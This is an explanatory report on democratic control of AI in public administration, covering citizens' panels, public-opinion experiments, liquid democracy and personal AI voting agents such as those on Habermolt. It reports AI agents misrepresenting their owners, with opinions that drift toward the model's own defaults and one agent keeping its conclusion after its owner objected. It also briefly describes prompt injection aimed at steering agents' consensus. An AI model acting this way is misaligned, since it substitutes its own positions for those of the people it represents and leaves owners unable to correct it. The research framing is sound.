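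Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to tell such promises apart. Their Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an authority, such as a government or an AI company, has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the score at which Denise's ministry refuses a claim, the levels would look like this:

| Level | What happens to the threshold of 70 |
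|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry sets it alone |
| 1 | A citizens' panel gives advice, which the ministry uses as it likes |
| 2 | The panel sets a precise figure, which applies unless the minister vetoes or amends it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The panel's figure is binding, provided that it is lawful and feasible |
| 4 | A binding panel also meets automatically, for instance whenever wrongful refusals exceed 10% |
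| 5 | Citizens' bodies, checking one another, also decide when panels meet and how they work |

An authority can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an Oversight Board that Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts but at level 1 for its advice on general policy. They add that the board was not designed to represent the public. Similarly, Denise's tribunal binds the ministry only on her own claim.

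The framework distinguishes between whether an authority has committed itself to obey and whether it can bind itself, technically and legally. Macron committed himself to obey but could not bind himself. A ministry may not be allowed to bind itself. Besides the rule against passing on a delegated power, English law generally stops ministers from promising in advance how they will use a discretion, so a level 3 panel would need an act of parliament. A later parliament could repeal that act, but only openly. Level 2 is easier to set up because the minister keeps a veto, though they must use it in public and within fixed rules.

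Making the panel's decision technically binding could be quite simple. The ministry could run the model on a licence that expires on a set date and that the panel or the audit office has the power to renew. If the panel said no, the software would stop without anybody having to order officials to switch it off. But if the ministry had no fallback, the panel would feel the same pressure to renew as a parliament does when the permission it gave is about to expire.

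Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the levels too fast. If a panel is poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding decision may commit everyone to a mistake. They suggest that a decision could be binding for a limited time, such as two years, or until a stated condition is met. They also answer the objection that democratic processes would slow AI development, arguing that these processes need not be slow if enough is invested in them. They offer little evidence on what a good process costs for a routine government system. A panel of 50 people meeting for four days at £150 a day would cost £30,000 in payments to members, before paying for experts, facilitators and travel. That seems reasonable for a threshold that affects thousands of claims a year, but not for every software update.

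If a panel meets only once, the system may also have changed by the time the panel's decision takes effect. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) proposes "democracy-in-the-loop", in which groups of citizens can repeatedly examine the system, argue about it and adjust it. The name plays on "human-in-the-loop", the usual term for having one person supervise a system. Ohren and colleagues object that one supervisor can't represent a divided society and usually has no power to question what the system is for. A related idea, "society-in-the-loop", feeds the public's values into the system but often assumes that the public agrees on them.

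The method depends on "meaningful frictions", deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think. About 70 people tried some of these in four workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in late 2024. Each group discussed how the EU should help workers as AI changes their jobs, with a chatbot based on GPT-4 as its "expert". During the discussion, a group could question the chatbot only after all its members had agreed on the wording of the question. Participants could also see the chatbot's 30 sources and choose among them. A quiz sorted participants into one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic", which influenced the chatbot's answers, and they could see how it had sorted them.

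Having to agree on one question made participants discuss what they wanted to know. Many criticised the eight types as crude and divisive. Their trust in the sources varied by place. The Kraków group dismissed government documents, and the Madrid group was wary of news media. Ohren and colleagues conclude that the obstacles encouraged curiosity and criticism more than frustration, although some technical glitches were merely annoying. Their evidence consists of field notes and interviews with the facilitators, and they had no comparison group without the obstacles. The participants also did not represent the public, since half of those in Brussels came from policymaking bodies and all of those in Kraków were economics students.

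These workshops tested AI as an aid to discussion, not citizens' control over a system that decides claims. Still, Denise's ministry could borrow the idea. Before each retraining of the model, a panel that included people who had claimed the allowance could see ten anonymised refusals, ask for each to be run again without one piece of data, and say which data the ministry should stop using. If one of the files involved a brother's post, somebody on the panel might well recognise the problem. Ten random files could easily miss such a case, so the panel, like an auditor, should draw some of them from successful appeals. Waiting for the panel would cost money if the update fixed an urgent fault, so the ministry would need a way to make emergency repairs first and bring them to the panel afterwards.

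## How do citizens react when government delegates to AI?

Most voters will hear about the model in Denise's ministry from the news, if at all, rather than by sitting on a panel that examines refusals. Their reaction may decide whether the minister expands the system or drops it. Wuttke and colleagues ran an experiment on how people react when a system is hard to assess, is hard to contest or creates dependency.

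The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed the answers of 1,198 after excluding three who failed both attention checks. Each person read three short texts (vignettes) about how the state might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail. For each topic, the researchers picked one of five versions at random. One version described human officials doing the work, slowly and with some mistakes. Another described an AI system with benefits such as speed and consistency. The other three repeated those benefits and added a paragraph about one problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI (dependency), people could hardly challenge its decisions (contestability), or nobody knew how it reached them (assessability).

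After each vignette, participants rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average scores were:

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, with a dependency problem | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, with a contestability problem | 2.76 | 5.36 |
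| The same, with an assessability problem | 2.66 | 5.43 |

People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more but felt slightly less in control. Wuttke and colleagues think even the best use of AI in government may have this side effect. They call the effect on perceived control robust in all three areas, but for welfare alone it was only 0.23 and just missed statistical significance.

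Once people also read about a problem, their trust fell below the level for human officials and their sense of lost control rose sharply. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of them wanted the state to use less AI. The paper's statistical models imply that about 17% of those who read about human officials wanted the same.

### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues conclude that AI in government could suffer "failure by success", a term that covers both public opinion and the loss of expertise. They predict that early uses will save time and win trust, so governments will use AI more widely. They expect trust and perceived control to fall as more people then learn how hard the systems are to understand, challenge or replace. The problem vignettes are meant to give people today the knowledge that the public might have in a few years.

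But the vignettes describe much harm beyond the problems they are named after. In the welfare vignette on dependency, the agency has laid off staff, cannot find the cause of "systematic errors" and is "at the mercy of the AI system". The tax vignette on contestability ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". In the welfare vignette on assessability, critics warn that the AI might treat single parents and minorities worse. Readers may have objected to the errors or the discrimination more than to the dependency or the secrecy. A better test of dependency would describe an office that has laid off its caseworkers and whose AI has so far worked well.

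The human version describes officials as slow and inconsistent, but not as hiding their reasons or making appeals nearly impossible. Real officials sometimes do these things, as Dutch parents found when the tax authority withheld papers from the courts. The dependency vignette raised the sense of lost control by 1.29 points, of which AI with benefits accounts for 0.36 and the added paragraph for 0.93. No participant read a similar paragraph about human officials, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.93 is due to AI in particular. If such a paragraph had raised the score by, say, 0.8, very little of it would be.

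Similar wording in the vignettes and the questions may also have influenced the results. The contestability vignette on tax attributes important decisions to "an anonymous machine", and participants were then asked whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives. The shared word can't explain the whole effect, since the dependency vignette on tax doesn't use it and had a similar effect. The benefits vignettes stress speed, and one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". A vignette in which the tax office hired more people and paid refunds within a week might have raised trust just as much.

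The three problems produced almost identical scores, which could mean that people care about them equally or that they reacted to the bleak tone of all three. An earlier test with 301 people suggests that participants understood the specific problems. For example, those who read about dependency agreed much more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI, a rise of 1.57 points. But reading only about the benefits of AI also raised agreement, by 0.81 points, so people partly inferred dependency from the mere use of AI.

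The prediction is harder to support, because the researchers did not follow anyone over time. People read each vignette for at least 30 seconds and gave their reactions straight away. Failure by success requires that the problems happen, that the public notices them, and that people don't just get used to the technology. Public anger may also have little effect on elections. After more than two years of criticism of Robodebt, Australians re-elected the government that ran it.

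The sample resembled the UK population in age, sex and political affiliation, but it was not a probability sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. The comparison between versions is still fair because participants were assigned to them at random. The percentages are less certain to hold for the whole country, since people who earn money by answering questions online may be unusually comfortable with technology.

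The working paper also gives the same figure, 45.4%, for two shares of the people who read about human officials: those who wanted more AI and those who felt a lack of control. This looks like a copying error, but both figures fit the paper's other results. Its models for the separate subjects imply that about 44% wanted more AI. An average of 4.14 for lost control, with a typical spread of answers, would put slightly under half of people above the midpoint of 4. The researchers have put their data online, so readers can check both figures.

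### Would people rather have AI than politicians?

Surveys on this question seem to contradict each other. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation charity. In that poll, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it at all. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, based on surveys in many countries, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. About 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. The same organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports a consistent pattern over three rounds of questions between March and August 2025.

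In a later round, however, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decided on their behalf, and 8.4% chose a human who did. Almost half (49.7%) wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they don't represent the world's population, because 67% were under 35 and all had reliable internet access.

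These answers are compatible. People may trust a chatbot more than a politician simply because they have a low opinion of politicians. They also choose their own chatbot and can stop using it, whereas Denise did not choose the ministry's model. The most popular answer was deciding for oneself, which is possible for a neighbourhood budget but not for 20,000 housing claims a quarter. The survey is therefore weak evidence of whether claimants would prefer an official or a model when somebody else has to decide.

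People may also be willing to share power with AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. A quarter of the weight can be a lot of power. If it worked like votes in a parliament, with 25 for the AI and 75 for politicians, then politicians opposed by the AI would need more than 50 of the 75 votes to win. The AI would therefore settle every question on which politicians were split less than two to one, which the participants may not have worked out.

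Few people have voted for AI when they had the chance. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, a candidate who promised to let AI run the city received 516 votes in 2022, fewer than in an earlier election. But candidates without a large party behind them usually do badly, so the result doesn't clearly show what voters think about AI.

### Why the answers differ

Support for more AI varies widely with the task. In estimates based on Wuttke and colleagues' models, about 55% of people who had read about human officials wanted more AI after the welfare vignette, 45% after the tax vignette and 32% after the bail vignette. The welfare vignette described waits of four to six weeks that could cause hardship, which may explain some of the appeal of a faster system.

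The Collective Intelligence Project also found more resistance when the stakes were higher. Even if AI decided more accurately than humans, 70.6% of people thought it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely shared reason, which better accuracy would not address, was that humans should make these decisions because humans are the ones affected. For everyday administrative decisions, by contrast, about 45% preferred help from AI and 27% from a person.

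A housing claim can involve both routine calculation and judgement. Denise might be happy for software to add up her income. Deciding whether her brother's post means that she has a partner requires judgement, and she could lose the flat if the decision is wrong. A survey that asks about "AI in welfare" doesn't distinguish between these tasks.

Trust in government can either raise or lower support for delegating to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes a Thai study in which people who trusted the government more also tended to trust its AI more. This is plausible because the government chooses the system and decides what it is for. But in surveys about replacing politicians with AI, people who distrust politicians have a reason to say yes. The same person might therefore welcome an AI that replaced ministers but reject one that ministers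 controlled. Albania's government presented its AI system Diella as a way to keep tenders away from people who could be corrupted, although an agency under the Prime Minister runs it.

Reactions may also differ by occupation. The review describes a 2020 survey in 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of both manufacturing and service workers. If that is still true, the people who buy these systems may overestimate how much claimants will welcome them.

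Many people also want a human to stay involved. In a 2020 German experiment summarised in the review, participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers, but the gap was smaller when AI supported people than when it replaced them. They consistently saw fully autonomous AI as illegitimate.

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) tested something closer to Denise's case. Its 43 participants used a self-service kiosk, which a person secretly operated, to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. Either the AI decided alone, the AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with the AI's advice. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, but with about 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. In interviews, participants wanted human involvement to be more than symbolic. They wanted to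 explain their circumstances before the decision and to have a conversation afterwards that would help them appeal.

If people feel reassured simply because a human is involved, a ministry can win their approval with little effort. Denise's ministry could truthfully announce that an official approves every refusal, without mentioning that he has 11 minutes for each file and accepts 97% of the recommendations. The contestability vignettes described almost exactly this situation, and it alarmed readers. So the public could react well or badly to the same office, depending on how much they knew about how the official reviewed files.

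People also care who sets the rules for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed people in seven countries packages of rules whose features varied at random. Respondents strongly favored regulation, and public over private governance, including in policing. But someone can want the state to set the rules and still not trust it to use AI well, for instance in its benefits office.

### Do people want a say, or just good results?

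Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in who decides, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. A fast and accurate AI system might increase output legitimacy without increasing input legitimacy. That would fit the benefits vignettes, which raised trust but made people feel less in control.

In Engel's tax experiment, participants paid for influence over how their taxes were spent. He interprets the experiment as evidence that they wanted influence mainly to get good results. The original paper, *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023), gives a more mixed picture. It tested 98 people in Trento, Italy. Under the rules, they were supposed to pay 30 of the 100 units of money they could earn, but they knew that nobody would check.

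Participants paid 4.3 units on average when a computer picked the recipient at random. They paid 8.2 when all the money went to the most popular recipient, 10.9 when the top three shared it, and 11.5 when every recipient got a share in proportion to its support. They were also willing to give up between four and five units to have some influence. That amount depended little on how much influence they got and more on whether they liked the recipients they expected others to choose.

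Engel and colleagues concluded that having a say also has some value of its own. Their main evidence is that the differences between the schemes stayed exactly the same after they accounted for how many of the expected favourites each participant found acceptable. But the differences could hardly have changed, because every participant stated a payment for every scheme and accepted the same number of favourites each time. That number therefore could not explain why participants paid more under one scheme than another.

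The researchers found no clear sign that having a say raised payments less among people who approved of few recipients. This more informative test supports their conclusion, but 98 people are too few to rule out such a difference. People may plausibly value having a say for its own sake, but this experiment does not firmly establish that they do.

Outside the laboratory, *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* examined participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. Taking part made people see the government as more legitimate, and the effect lasted, but it did not improve tax compliance overall. Compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among other people. A citizens' panel on the threshold of 70 might also have opposite effects on these groups if voters saw it as the minister's own project.

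### Feeling in control and being in control

All the experiments and surveys above measure what people think. Perceived control is how much people feel that they, or their fellow citizens, control what government does. Actual control is whether they could change a decision or a system if they tried. Reading a vignette can lower perceived control within a minute without changing actual control, such as how hard it is to cancel a contract.

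Perceived and actual control can differ because ordinary people have little chance to compare them. Engel notes that an individual voter cannot really verify whether she influenced who sits in parliament, let alone a particular policy. She has to rely on trust, and research on why people obey the law suggests that this trust depends mainly on how officials or courts have treated her or someone close to her. A neighbour of Denise's who got his housing allowance within a day has no reason to wonder whether anybody could still run the office without the model.

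Voters may be content with a system that they cannot alter. Suppose the ministry pays most claims quickly, but its last experienced caseworker has left and the supplier holds the records. People may approve only because they assume that someone could step in if the results got worse, so good results and a lack of complaints do not show that nothing is wrong. An opinion poll would also miss most of the harm. In the earlier example, the ministry wrongly refused 120 of 20,000 claims, so a poll of 1,000 claimants would include about six of those people.

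Niu (2026) argues that AI may make such contentment more common. When AI helps large organisations process decisions, failures can become less visible and harder to contest even though the risk of failure is just as high. Niu compares this to Imperial China, where formal authority could stay in place while the actual power to govern moved to intermediaries. The argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in a benefits office. If Niu is right, failure by success may never reach the stage of public alarm, because the public won't learn about the problems. Random rechecks of refusals and yearly drills without the model would then be most valuable when there was no public demand for them.

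People can also be alarmed by a system they can change. Denise's ministry might publish that 12% of its refusals are wrong and that it has exceeded its legal limit. It might also have trained staff ready and 60 days to fix the model or suspend it. Someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the system was out of control, although the safeguards were working. Engel notes that transparency can damage trust by making occasional mistakes widely known. A minister might then scrap a system that was better than the alternative, and other ministries might decide to measure less.

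Alarm can also reduce people's actual control if they stop using rights that work. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 48.7% said the belief that their view would change nothing was one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions. If Denise thinks an appeal is hopeless, she won't send a statement from her brother, and she will lose £380 a month that a tribunal would have given her.

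General reassurance probably won't increase trust much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes research in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust, while their existing views on privacy and government mattered more. The ministry could instead tell refused claimants how many appeals succeeded last quarter, how long they took and what evidence helped. It could also ask claimants whether they think they could overturn a wrong refusal, and compare their answers with actual appeal results. In the earlier example, 30 of the 120 wrongly refused people won an appeal, so if most claimants were confident of winning, the ministry would need to improve the appeals process before working on its public image.

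Voters may still end a well-run system because they dislike it, and in a democracy they don't have to prove that their alarm is justified. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, some people said they would never let AI set a criminal sentence, even when told to assume that it was more accurate, so their objection didn't rest on a mistake about accuracy.

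## What if each citizen delegates to a personal AI representative?

In every case so far, the AI has worked for a public body, and Denise could influence it only through officials, courts and elections. Some people want to give each citizen her own AI representative, which she could correct or dismiss without asking a minister.

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes a 2018 proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo in which citizens would train personal bots by answering surveys and sharing data. The bots would negotiate laws with one another, and politicians would have a smaller role or none. Part of the attraction is that citizens would not have to choose policies in bundles, as they do in elections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis that develops Hidalgo's idea, points out that bundles save voters the effort of judging every proposal separately.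 Software might save them that effort and still let them support one party's housing policy and another's tax policy.

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a political proxy that would learn from its owner's voting history and conversations. It would act alone when her position was clear and ask her when it was not. It could also guess her answer to a new question and check the guess with her, so that both learned how often it needed to consult her. In the mildest version the proxy only advises her how to vote, while in the most radical, millions of proxies debate and pass laws. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) argues for something close to the radical version, with each owner deciding how much freedom to give her agent.

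In all these schemes the agent has to learn what its owner thinks, act for her, tell her what it did and change when she corrects it. Suppose parliament asked citizens' agents whether Denise's ministry should raise its threshold for refusing claims from 70 to 90. Denise's agent might have a note that she lost her allowance over her brother's post, and vote for 90. Or it might go by a note of something she once said about benefit cheats, and vote to keep 70. Either way it would send her a message that evening, and she would find out how it had voted only if she read it.

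### What happened on Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. Each agent first interviews its owner and saves what it learns in a "memory", a text document that she can edit. It checks the open discussions on a schedule she sets and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. In each discussion, it writes a short opinion in her name, may propose a statement that the whole group could accept, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform then combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs.

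A discussion has no fixed end. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents look again. If an owner edits anything her agent produced, the platform recalculates the winner. Each week she gets an email about the recent action by her agent that a language model rated most likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The paper does not describe the people behind the agents, who were presumably more interested in AI than most voters. The outcomes of the deliberations seem to have had no consequences.

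Opinions that agents wrote from memory tended to be similar. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, pairs of opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its owner on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinct, and opinions from agents that people ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the models' habits rather than the owners' views. That is plausible, but only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete an interview may already hold more distinctive views.

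Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only eight revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The few who explained their corrections mostly wanted weaker claims, extra considerations or simpler language. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions may have contributed to the strong claims, because they banned "however" and other hedges to prevent balanced summaries. Another user objected to their agent's argument for world government on the grounds that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

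Correcting an opinion usually updated the agent's memory and so its future opinions, but did not change similar opinions the agent had already submitted elsewhere. Users would have to find and correct those themselves, which would take more work the more discussions their agent had joined.

The winning statements were also vague. When Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, the platform's own method ranked as the most representative. But on a scale of readiness for action from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy), its statements averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Both judges were AI models, which also decided how representative each statement was, and nobody asked the owners whether the statements reflected their views.

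### How well can a model predict a vote?

Habermolt did not test its agents against their owners' actual choices, but the thesis on augmented democracy tested language models this way, using data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Six models learned from some of the choices and predicted the rest. Their predictions were generally better than those from a rule that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current software can probably do better.

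Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models short profiles of more than 10,000 Americans who had reported how they voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 or 2020. Each profile listed the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, the models named the candidate the person had reported voting for in about 85% of cases, and the Democratic vote share they predicted was within about three percentage points of the actual share.

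But the errors were larger for some groups than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger model, underestimated men's support for the Democrats by 8.5 to 10.6 points, depending on the election, and made the gap between men and women about three times its real size. Asking again did not help, because the model gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Instructing it to avoid under-representing racial groups raised the error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although that group had only 89 people. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy.

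When agents vote as their citizens would 85% of the time, the result can depend on how the errors are split between the two sides. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 citizens support a proposal and 480 oppose it, and their agents get 150 votes wrong. If the error rate is 15% on both sides, the agents cast 78 supporters' votes against the proposal and 72 opponents' votes for it, and it still passes with 514 votes. If they get 100 supporters and 50 opponents wrong, it fails with 470.

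A personal agent would know much more about its owner than these profiles contained. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes such agents for shareholder votes, cites research in which more personal detail made models more accurate and less biased. But Habermolt's longer memories had no obvious benefit, so what the details are and how the agent uses them probably matter.

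Accuracy is also the wrong standard if the agent is supposed to be a trustee and use its own judgement about what is good for its owner. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models act for 100 invented American voters in two roles. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote, and as trustees they estimated how each outcome would affect the person in the short and long term.

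When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes moved towards the models' default positions. Claude Sonnet's votes on contested issues matched its default position for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate, and for 72% when it acted as a trustee. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Trustees also agreed more with experts on issues such as carbon emissions, which Fulay and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But the models' default positions matched the experts' on all those issues, so the move towards the defaults could also explain the greater agreement with experts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out what is good for a particular person.

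### Lending a vote to another person

Liquid democracy let people lend their votes and take them back long before language models existed. A member can vote directly or hand her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on. According to Interaktive Demokratie's *Modeling Liquid Democracy* (2026), people can also choose different delegates for different topics, and revoke or reassign a delegation. The German Pirate Party adopted software for this in 2010. According to *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), one linguistics professor collected so many votes that Der Spiegel described his own vote as "like a decree".

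Concentrating votes in a few delegates can make decisions worse, even when everyone chooses a good delegate. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of 101 voters has an independent 60% chance of finding it. A majority vote is then right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. If 100 of the voters instead delegate to the remaining one, an expert who is right 70% of the time, the group is right only 70% of the time.

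Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) proved in *Liquid Democracy* that this problem is hard to avoid. They looked for a delegation rule that would sometimes beat direct voting and, in large electorates, never do noticeably worse. No "local" rule, under which each voter considers only the people she is connected to, can guarantee both, even if people delegate only to someone better informed. Such a voter can't tell whether everyone else is choosing the same expert. A rule that uses information about the whole network can do both, for instance by limiting how many votes one person may collect, but someone has to administer it.

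Halpern and colleagues reached a more hopeful result by changing the assumptions. In their model, a voter may delegate to anyone, not just an acquaintance, and whether she delegates and to whom are partly random. They proved that under several such patterns of delegation, no delegate is likely to collect too many votes, so liquid democracy passes both tests. A later article, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, found that people's observed delegation met the conditions of its positive theorems.

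But people may delegate too readily. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, proved that in a group with known experts, some delegation can always improve on everybody voting. In their laboratory experiments, however, participants delegated two to three times as often as the best strategy required. In three of four comparisons, groups that could delegate did worse than groups in which everyone voted, though the differences were not statistically significant. In resampled data, when the two methods gave different answers, universal voting was right more than two-thirds of the time.

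A second experiment, in which people judged for one second which way dots were moving, had similar results. Mooers and colleagues suggest that someone who compares her own 55% accuracy with an expert's 70% sees an obvious reason to delegate, but forgets that others are making the same comparison. People who could abstain but not delegate abstained at about the right rate.

These results concern questions with a right answer, such as whether a scoring model reduces wrong payments, so they don't settle how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. They also suggest that if people could press a button to have a well-informed AI vote for them, far more would press it than would be helpful.

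### Millions of agents on a few models

Personal agents may not solve the problem of the powerful professor, even though each represents only one person. If a million agents run on the same model, a fault in that model can influence a million votes. The protection of large numbers depends on people making different mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million agents is about as unreliable as the average of ten independent ones. (For n agents with correlation r, the equivalent number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).) *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) has begun to apply the tests of Kahng and colleagues to votes that are not independent.

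This kind of influence is also harder to see. A newspaper could write about the professor, but an update that made every agent slightly more favourable to one policy might look like a change in public opinion. An outsider could also exploit the similarity between agents. The augmented democracy thesis examines "prompt injection", in which someone words a contribution to change how a language model behaves, for instance to suppress an opinion or redirect a consensus. An injection that works on one agent will probably work on others that use the same model.

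Owners may also manipulate the process. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses people who choose strategically what to reveal to their own agents. A tenant who wants rents to rise by no more than 2% might tell her agent that she would accept only a freeze, hoping to bring the compromise closer to what she wants. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, acknowledge that people on Habermolt could do this or could each send in several agents.

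Using a variety of models would presumably help, but the outside agents on Habermolt were as similar to each other as the platform's own agents were. A better safeguard might be to ask 1,000 randomly chosen owners, before a result takes effect, how they would have voted, and compare their answers with their agents' votes. That would reveal an overall error of more than about three percentage points, though finding errors within small groups would take a larger sample.

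### Does the power to recall an agent give control?

Ending a personal agent's authority should be technically simple if the agent's designers plan for it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that act inside people's online accounts, for example to shop or book travel. It defines the right to use such an agent as revocable, limited in scope and tied to the user's identity, so that the agent represents her but never owns the account. In practice, the agent should have its own key rather than its owner's password, so that she can cancel the key and keep using the account. The key can also expire automatically. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchain permissions with time and spending limits. A citizen could similarly let her agent vote only on housing, and only until 31 December.

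The platform also has to admit the agent. Zhang and Xu point out that a platform that can block any agent has power over the user, while one that must admit every agent may be unsafe. They propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet set standards, including that users can revoke them and auditors can check them. For voting, the platform would be the state. A government that could reject agents at will could decide who had a representative, so an independent body would have to certify agents.

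Knowing when to use the power is harder. An agent that is wrong 15% of the time makes about 30 mistakes in 200 votes. If its owner read ten of those votes at random, she would have an 80% chance of finding at least one mistake. But to recognize a mistake she would need her own opinion on each question, and she got the agent because she had no time to form one. Habermolt's weekly email reduces the reading, but the model that picks the riskiest action compares it with the agent's memory, so if the memory is wrong, the action may look faithful. The owner has the same information asymmetry with her agent that a ministry has with its supplier.

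Checking an agent's votes also conflicts with the secret ballot. To correct her agent, Denise needs a record of how it voted, but a violent partner or an employer could demand to see it. Either could be dangerous even without a dictatorship, although Lavi suggests that people might need political anonymity less once power was widely shared.

Delegation may also weaken people's ability to judge the agent. In the same AI Frontiers article, Schneier and Sanders note that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and worry that they could lose their own convictions if they started to believe the AI's version of them. A user who accepted her agent's account of her views would find no errors in it. Nobody seems to have followed users of AI representatives for long enough to measure this effect.

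Finally, Denise can dismiss her agent, but she can't undo a decision its vote helped make. If parliament kept the threshold at 70 after a vote of everyone's agents, dismissing hers would change only one vote next time. Habermolt avoids this problem by recalculating the result after every edit. That works for a statement on a website, but a benefits office couldn't pay claims under a rule that might change every hour. Results could instead stay provisional for a month while owners checked their agents' votes, but the delay would achieve little by itself if only one owner in eleven ever revised anything, as on Habermolt.

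### Should AI speak for citizens or help them speak?

Lechterman doubts that politicians are only a means of processing preferences. Good ones negotiate, bring in experts and exercise moral judgement, and electing them lets other people get on with their own work. They also have to compete for everyone's approval, whereas direct democracy, with or without bots, may favour citizens with more education, free time or motivation. A retired lawyer might correct her agent every evening, while Denise, between shifts, would leave hers alone. Lechterman's more basic objection is that Hidalgo's plan neglects deliberation. Many theorists think people need to exchange reasons in public to discover which of their preferences are prejudices or mistakes. An agent trained on last year's preferences would carry those mistakes into the negotiation.

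Lechterman also discusses the argument that democracy lets people see their society as partly their own work, and that they might feel like strangers in a society governed by AI, even if it were governed well. He presents this as an objection to rule by a single AI. The objection is weaker against a bot that follows its owner's wishes, but it may become somewhat stronger again if the owner never learns what the bot negotiated.

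Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, therefore want AI to help people deliberate without replacing them. It could translate, summarise thousands of comments, or show opponents where they already agree. They cite an experiment in which a model suggested politer wording to people arguing about politics, which improved mutual understanding without changing policy views. In another, a model asked people to set out the arguments for their own position. Extreme positions became less common, and participants felt just as much in control. Enríquez and colleagues concede that these results come from carefully designed settings and don't show that the tools work reliably elsewhere.

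The line between helping a voter decide and replacing her is blurry. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks her about a social media ban for under-15s. If it asks how worried she is about children's mental health, she leans towards the ban, but if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online, she leans against it. An assistant that only asks questions can therefore influence her answer. And if a voter always follows her AI's advice, the AI is effectively her representative.

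The defenders' best reply is that many people have no voice at all. Low and Duys accept that an agent can predict someone's view without having a mandate to act for her, and that people may lose civic skills by sending a bot. But they say they don't want to replace people who already take part. Their example is a tenants' committee that decides on a rent increase while most tenants are at work. An agent could at least put an absent tenant's view to the committee, whereas an assistant that summarises the committee's papers wouldn't help a tenant who never opens them.

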